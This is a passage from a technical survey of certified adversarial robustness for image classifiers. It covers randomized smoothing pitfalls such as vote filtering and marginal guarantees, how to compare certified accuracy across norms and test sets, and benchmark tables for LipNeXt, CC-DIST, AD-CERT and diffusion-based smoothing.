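Voráček and Hein use the same trick on images, constructing a two-class classifier that gets 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company with a leaked test set could pass a robustness test by combining such a classifier with an ordinary network.

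Their repair rounds every noisy image to a fixed grid of pixel values before the base classifier receives it. The program draws the rounded values directly, using random whole numbers and precomputed probabilities, so it never adds noise in floating point. In the example above, the repaired program certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, and the time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when the program reused the same noise for all images. The rounding step is now part of the classifier, so the deployed system has to include it.

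### Discarding noisy copies before the vote

A developer may want a smoothed classifier to ignore noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure. The smoothing theorem then applies to the probability that a copy is both retained and assigned to a given class. It does not apply to the class's share of the retained copies, because that share is a ratio whose denominator also changes when an attacker moves the input. If the system discards nine copies in ten and one class wins 90% of the rest, the joint probability is 0.09, so putting 0.9 into the radius formula would not give a valid certificate.

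Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, prove that such filtering can make the certificate arbitrarily wrong. For any share between one half and 1, there is a filter that gives the top class that share of the retained votes while the decision boundary is arbitrarily close to the input. Their construction uses a single number as input. The filter discards every copy between −T and T, and the classifier assigns copies below −T to class 1 and copies above T to class 2. The decision boundary is therefore at 0. With σ = 1, T = 3 and an input of −0.335, class 1 gets 90% of the retained votes. The one-versus-rest formula then gives a radius of 1.28, nearly four times the distance to the boundary. With T = 10, an input 0.11 from the boundary gives the same 90%.

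Counting discarded copies in the total fixes the problem. At T = 3, the joint probabilities are 0.00385 and 0.00043, and the runner-up formula gives a radius of 0.335 from them, exactly the distance to the boundary. This fix needs no extra runs of the network and does not change the predictions.

Khilji and colleagues also tested AuditVotes, a released system that keeps only noisy copies on which the network's confidence exceeds 0.9. They selected 128 test images without looking at the network's output, searched for label changes inside the computed radii, and confirmed 12 with fresh samples. The table shows the share of all CIFAR-10 test images counted as correctly classified and certified at radius 0.5 under each calculation.

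| Calculation | Share reported |
|---|---|
| Filtered, share of retained copies | 60.07% |
| Filtered, share of all copies | 32.02% |
| No filter | 39.17% |

The filter appears to add 21 percentage points, but with a valid calculation it loses 7.

If a filter retains a convex set of inputs, such as a box of permitted values, the ordinary formula remains valid for the retained shares. For certain other filters, a proven limit on the spread of the retained copies also gives a valid certificate, which can be larger than the one from joint probabilities.

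A deployed system can also violate the theorem's assumptions if its base classifier has memory. Voráček and Hein give the example of a base classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and the other class afterwards. All the certification samples may fall within the first million calls, in which case they provide no evidence about later predictions.

### Guarantees for each input and on average

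Two certificates with the same radius can give different guarantees, even when the theorem, program and classifier all match. Apart from the problems above, guarantees from Lipschitz constants, bound propagation and exhaustive search are certain for each input. A guarantee from randomized smoothing holds for each input with confidence 1 − α, provided the program divides α correctly among its bounds. The chance of error comes from the noise, so it applies to every input, including one an attacker has chosen.

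The chance of a false certificate adds up over many inputs. With α = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 images may contain about ten false certificates on average. To be 99.9% confident that all 10,000 are right, a developer can set α to 10⁻⁷ for each image. If all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label and σ = 0.5, this reduces the certified radius only from 1.91 to 1.80.

Zargarbashi and colleagues offer a faster method with a weaker guarantee. They replace the smoothing certificate with a proxy, a quick test such as whether the network's highest score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a calibration set of unlabelled inputs so that, on average over future inputs, at most a share α are both accepted by the proxy and given a different prediction because of an attack. This is called a marginal guarantee. On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14 and α = 0.05, the proxy accepted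 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for smoothing, and needed one run of the network for the certification step instead of 1,950. A variant that uses smoothing when the proxy rejects an image accepted 72.4%, but it needed 779 runs on average and its guarantee is still only marginal.

The 5% is a share of all inputs, so up to 8.9% of approved inputs could be wrong. The errors can also cluster. With 1,000 equally common ImageNet classes, the guarantee would still hold if attacks succeeded on every image from 50 of them. A marginal guarantee is therefore a poor substitute for a targeted one when the dangerous cases are rare. If malignant tumours make up 3% of a clinic's images, a 5% limit allows the proxy to approve an attacked prediction for all of them.

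The average also covers possible calibration sets, so a particular set may give an error rate above α. Before any attack, the inputs must statistically resemble the calibration inputs, so a change of camera or patient population can invalidate the guarantee. A pointwise certificate does not require this resemblance.

### A short checklist

- Find out where each constant comes from. A proof must supply an upper limit, whereas sampled gradients, gradient ascent and power iteration can all give values that are too low.
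- Attack the classifier inside the certified radius, especially near its edge. For a smoothed classifier, confirm any label change with fresh noise.
- Run the certifying program on cases with known answers. A tie between the top scores must not receive a certificate, and halving one layer's weights while doubling the next layer's must leave a ReLU network without biases with the same radii.
- Check that the proof covers the number format and software of the deployed system. Look for very large biases that cancel if the network comes from someone else.
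- Compare the deployed classifier with the certified one step by step, including rounding, filters and any memory of earlier inputs.
- For smoothing, check that the total includes every noisy copy drawn in the main sample.
- Establish whether α limits the chance of error for each input or only the average over inputs.

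## Comparing certified results

Two valid certificates may not be comparable. A figure such as "65% certified" depends on the network, the method, and the evaluators' choice of images, attacker and time limit.

### What has to match

Jung and Szyller describe their tests in the detail a reader needs to compare results. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with CROWN-IBP, they count an image as certified at a given ε only if the lower bounds on all nine margins are positive. They test ℓ∞ changes of 0 to 10/255 in steps of 1/255, then 12, 14 and 16/255, and record the largest value at which each image is certified. For a smoothed network, they give the noise (σ = 0.25), the pilot sample (100 copies), the main sample (10,000), the error probability (α = 0.001) and the ℓ2 radius (0.25).

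The type of guarantee and its target classes matter most when comparing certified results. In Xin and colleagues' cat example, narrowing the list of harmful classes from all nine other classes to "dog" more than doubled the certified share without changing the network. The denominator also matters, because some papers count every certified image and others count only the correctly classified ones.

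Results for different norms must be converted to the same norm before they can be compared. For an input of d numbers, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers ℓ∞ changes up to r/√d. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites work that achieved leading ℓ∞ results by converting smoothing radii in this way. On CIFAR-10, covering ℓ∞ changes of 2/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, and covering 8/255 takes 1.74. The ℓ1 ball is smaller than the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of the same radius, so a given radius is easier to certify in ℓ1. One network in Lin and colleagues' comparison certified 59.4% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 1, and comparing that figure directly with ℓ2 results would overstate the network's relative robustness.

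The choice of test images can shift a result by several percentage points. De Palma certified a Tiny-ImageNet network on 27.9% of the whole test set but on 32.6% of its first 500 images. On ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the certified share was 5.6% for the first 500 images and averaged 14.1% for the full set. A random sample of 500 would almost never be that far off, so the images are probably not in random order.

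Estimates from very small samples are even less reliable. Melis and colleagues estimated the certified accuracy of their adversarially trained networks at about zero because the verifier proved none of the first 10 images robust within 1,000 seconds each. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with a true share as high as 26%. De Palma tested similar networks on 500 images and certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, but 17.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

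For smoothing, the number of noisy copies limits the certified radius. With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 0.95 from 100,000 copies, 0.80 from 10,000 and 0.62 from 1,000. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists several methods that, with σ = 0.25, certify more than 90% of MNIST digits at radius 0.75 but no digits at radius 1, which is above the limit. With σ = 0.5, even plain smoothing certified 70.6% at radius 1. Many papers therefore report the best σ for each radius, as Carlini and colleagues did on ImageNet. A row of such figures describes several classifiers, so a user who deploys one of them will not get every figure in the row.

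Extra training images can matter more than network design. Adding artificially generated images to the training set raised the certified accuracy of one LipNeXt network on CIFAR-10 by 11.6 points at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on the same dataset in which each doubling of the training set added about five points.

The verifier and its time limit also have to match. Kaulen and colleagues retrained SABR networks and certified them with CROWN, an incomplete verifier. They could not compare their results with those in the original paper because SABR's developers had not published any from an incomplete verifier.

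Finally, comparisons of certified accuracy should also report clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) trains networks while adjusting the Lipschitz constant until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. Reducing the CIFAR-10 training set from 50,000 images to 10,000 raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 from 25.8% to 37.6%, but lowered clean accuracy from 86.9% to 77.4%. The smaller dataset led the method to a Lipschitz constant of 15.7 instead of 34.7, which made the certificates larger.

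### Averages against one target per image

Early papers on bound propagation often reported an average radius against a single target per image. The 2018 papers on Fast-Lin and CROWN did this, using a random class, the least likely class or the runner-up as the target. None of these averages is the average untargeted radius, as an example with two inputs and two rival classes shows:

| | Radius against class A | Radius against class B | Untargeted radius |
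|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Input 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The average for each target is 0.6, three times the untargeted average. Using the lower target average as the worst case would still be wrong, because the nearest class differs between the inputs. The correct calculation takes the minimum over the targets for each input and then averages those minimums.

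A random target also gives 0.6 here on average. With more classes, it is rarely the nearest class: if each image has one nearest class, a random target matches it for one image in nine on CIFAR-10 and one in 999 on ImageNet. The other two conventions depend on the scores. If the runner-up is the nearer class for both inputs, the runner-up average is 0.2 and the least-likely average is 1.0. If the runner-up is the farther class for both, the two figures swap. The runner-up average is safe for methods that divide every margin by the same constant, such as smoothing with known probabilities, because the runner-up is then always the nearest class, but bound propagation doesn't guarantee this.

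The same problem affects certified shares. At ε = 0.5, each target in the example has a certificate for half the inputs, but no input has an untargeted guarantee. Published shares for all K − 1 targets still bound the untargeted share. The untargeted uncertified share is at least the largest uncertified share for any one target and at most the sum of the uncertified shares for all targets. If each of nine targets leaves 2% of the same set of images uncertified, the untargeted certified share is between 82% and 98%.

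Even an average of untargeted radii can be misleading. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* reports average certified radii on MNIST, with σ = 0.25, of 0.716 for plain smoothing and 0.767 for smoothing with a denoiser. But plain smoothing certified more digits at radius 0.25 (93.8% against 92.4%). The denoiser helped only at larger radii, such as 0.75, where it raised certified accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4%. A user who needs protection only up to 0.25 would do better with plain smoothing, despite its lower average. Reporting certified accuracy at several values of ε avoids this problem.

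### The bracket around true robust accuracy

For a given network, set of images, norm and ε, the true robust accuracy lies between two figures that researchers can measure:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. More verification time can raise the lower bound, and a stronger attack can reduce the upper one. Whether the verifier missed proofs or the attack missed counterexamples cannot be determined from the size of the gap.

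The table shows three CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Melis and colleagues trained the last two with the same teacher and settings. The certified figure for the first network covers only 500 images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma's adversarially trained teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CC-DIST, retrained | 81.0% | 70.0% | 59.8% |
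| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.2% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the three, but it may not be the most robust. Its true robust accuracy is between 65.2% and 68.4%, while CC-DIST's is between 59.8% and 70.0%. The teacher may be more robust than either. AD-CERT is still the best choice for a user who needs proofs, since only certified images come with a guarantee.

A network is more robust than another on a test set if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack. At ε = 8/255, SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.4% and AD-CERT has an accuracy under attack of 36.7%, so SortNet is more robust on this test set. Better verifiers could not reverse this result.

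Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bracket the true robust accuracy only if both are measured at the same ε. Chiron and colleagues follow the conventions of two research communities, reporting attacks at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 but certificates at 36/255, or 0.141. Their network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified accuracy of 55.9% and an accuracy under attack of 47.5%, which would be impossible at a single ε. Clean accuracy, which was 63.1%, is a usable upper limit instead, so the true robust accuracy at 0.141 is between 55.9% and 63.1%.

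The network with Lipschitz constant 128 had a clean accuracy of 88.6%, but its certificates are almost useless. Its certified accuracy at 0.141 was only 0.8%, although 32.8% of images were still classified correctly under attacks of size 0.5. At least as many would be classified correctly under an equally good attack limited to 0.141, so the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack at that size is at least 32 percentage points.

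An attack on a smoothed classifier has to change the majority vote, so attacking the base classifier alone does not give an upper limit on the smoothed classifier's robustness.

### Current ℓ2 results without sampling

LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy in nearly every column of Hu, Hu and Fredrikson's comparisons. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at three ℓ2 radii. Each certificate is deterministic and requires one run of the network.

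| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million weights | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet's layers | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
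| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Among networks trained without generated images, the best one depends on the radius. The larger LipNeXt leads at 36/255, the smaller one at 72/255, and AOL, a design from 2022, at 108/255, but AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in the table. With generated images, a network using the layers of BRONet, an orthogonal network from 2025, comes within 1.3 points of the largest LipNeXt at the two larger radii.

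On ImageNet, each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained separate LipNeXt networks for the two radii.

| Network | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51 million weights | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet, 86 million weights | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet, 86 million weights | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
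| LipNeXt, 1 billion weights | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that LipNeXt improves on earlier work by 3 points at radius 36/255 and 8 points at radius 1. At 36/255, however, LipNeXt leads the BRONet trained with generated images by only half a point, with more than 20 times as many weights. LipNeXt might also gain from such images, as it did on CIFAR-10. At radius 1 its lead is much clearer, and clean accuracy more than doubled.

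### Current ℓ∞ results

The best ℓ∞ results at small ε come from ReLU networks trained for certification and then verified with branch and bound. The next table covers CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. De Palma's CC-DIST adds a teacher to CC-IBP, and SABR-Dist adds the same kind of teacher to SABR.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
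| CC-DIST, mean of six runs | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SABR-Dist, mean of four runs | 81.2% | 70.1% | 64.3% |
| CC-IBP, mean of six runs | 79.8% | 69.0% | 63.5% |

At ε = 8/255, the results are:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 54.8% | – | 40.4% |
| AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| SABR, mean of four runs | 52.3% | 36.0% | 35.2% |
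| CC-DIST, mean of six runs | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |

De Palma's repeated runs help judge small leads. At 8/255, the 95% interval for CC-DIST's mean certified accuracy is ±0.5 points, so single runs typically differ from the mean by about half a point. AD-CERT's lead of 0.8 points could therefore be partly due to chance. At 2/255, single runs of CC-DIST vary by only about a quarter of a point, so the lead of 0.7 points is more convincing.

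A network's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the certified accuracy that any verifier could prove for it. At 8/255, a perfect verifier could add at most 1.4 points to the certified accuracy of any ReLU network in the table, so larger gains require different networks or training. At 2/255, it could add up to 6.2 points for CC-DIST.

Running time per image is harder to state for these methods because it depends on how many images need a long search. De Palma allowed at most 600 seconds per image. If all the images in CC-DIST's 6.2-point gap at 2/255 took the full 600 seconds, they alone would add an average of 37 seconds per test image, or 58 seconds per certified image. SortNet has Lipschitz constant 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, so it needs only one run of the network to certify an image.

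A network certified in ℓ2 can also compete at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 108/255 covers ℓ∞ changes up to 1.95/255. The largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at that ℓ2 radius, about nine points below AD-CERT at 2/255, but its clean accuracy is over 13 points higher and its certificate takes one run of the network. LipNeXt is also much larger and was trained with generated images.

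Certified ℓ∞ accuracy remains low on large datasets. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, CC-DIST correctly classifies 28.6% of unperturbed images and certifies 14.1% at ε = 1/255.

### Smoothing results on ImageNet

Smoothing certifies many more ImageNet images than any deterministic method. The strongest versions remove the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that outperforms all others in its ImageNet comparison except those that use diffusion models, and runs 9 to 12 times faster than those.

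The table uses Carlini and colleagues' 2022 figures for smoothing with a diffusion model. Later versions may do better, so these figures are a lower bound on the current best. The adversarially trained networks, from 2019, are the strongest older baseline.

| ℓ2 radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Diffusion model | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| 1 | Diffusion model | 77.1% | 54.3% |
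| 1 | Adversarial training | – | 45.0% |
| 2 | Diffusion model | 60.0% | 29.5% |
| 2 | Adversarial training | – | 28.0% |

At radius 1, the diffusion system certifies 54.3% of images and the largest LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. At radius 36/255 (about 0.141), LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. The diffusion system certifies 71.1% at radius 0.5, and those certificates also hold at the smaller radius, so the difference there is at least 29.9 points. Part of this difference comes from the diffusion system's classifier, which used extra training data. The smoothing guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong for each image.

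For a smoothed classifier, "clean accuracy" can mean either the share of correct predictions or certified accuracy at radius 0, which leaves out images on which the program abstains. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* reports the two separately, and one can rise while the other falls.

The drawback is computing time. Zargarbashi and colleagues ran a ResNet 2,000 times per ImageNet image, including 50 runs to choose the label, and certified the correct label at radius 0.14 for 56.1% of images. Dividing all runs by the number of certified images gives about 3,600 runs per certified image, compared with 2.4 for LipNeXt, though each run of LipNeXt's two-billion-weight network takes far more computation than a run of a ResNet.

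Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds to certify one ImageNet image by randomized smoothing with the standard 100,000 noisy copies. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take 71 days. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson point out that most evaluations of smoothing use at most 1,000 images for this reason. With 1,000 images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so smaller differences between papers may be due to chance, especially if the papers used different images.

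### Choosing a method

For full-size photographs and ℓ2 attacks, smoothing with a diffusion model is the best choice if the user can run the network thousands of times and accept a small chance of error. It works with an existing classifier, even one whose weights are secret. However, the user has to deploy the smoothed classifier, so ordinary predictions also need many runs.

A Lipschitz network is preferable if the system must return a certificate with every answer in real time, or if the user needs a guarantee without sampling error. On CIFAR-10 the loss of accuracy is now modest, at least with generated training images. On ImageNet it is still large, and at all but small radii most images get no certificate. The developer also has to train the network from scratch, so this option is unsuitable for a classifier already in use.

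For ℓ∞ attacks at small ε, certified training followed by branch and bound certifies the most images. It suits an audit before deployment better than a live system, because a difficult image can take ten minutes to verify. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet is more robust and faster to certify.

If the user needs a proof about an existing network exactly as it is, only bound propagation and exhaustive search are likely to help. They can work well on small networks, but they usually yield few proofs on a larger one trained only to resist attacks, as with the 1.2% for De Palma's teacher.

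The ranking of methods may change when only a few misclassifications matter. For example, a method with lower untargeted certified accuracy can be better at ruling out "benign" for malignant tumours if it computes a separate bound for each pair of classes. Users who need a specific targeted guarantee should compare methods on that guarantee. If developers publish each test image's true class, predicted class and certified radius against each of the other K − 1 classes, anyone can compute the untargeted result or the result for any set of harmful classes.
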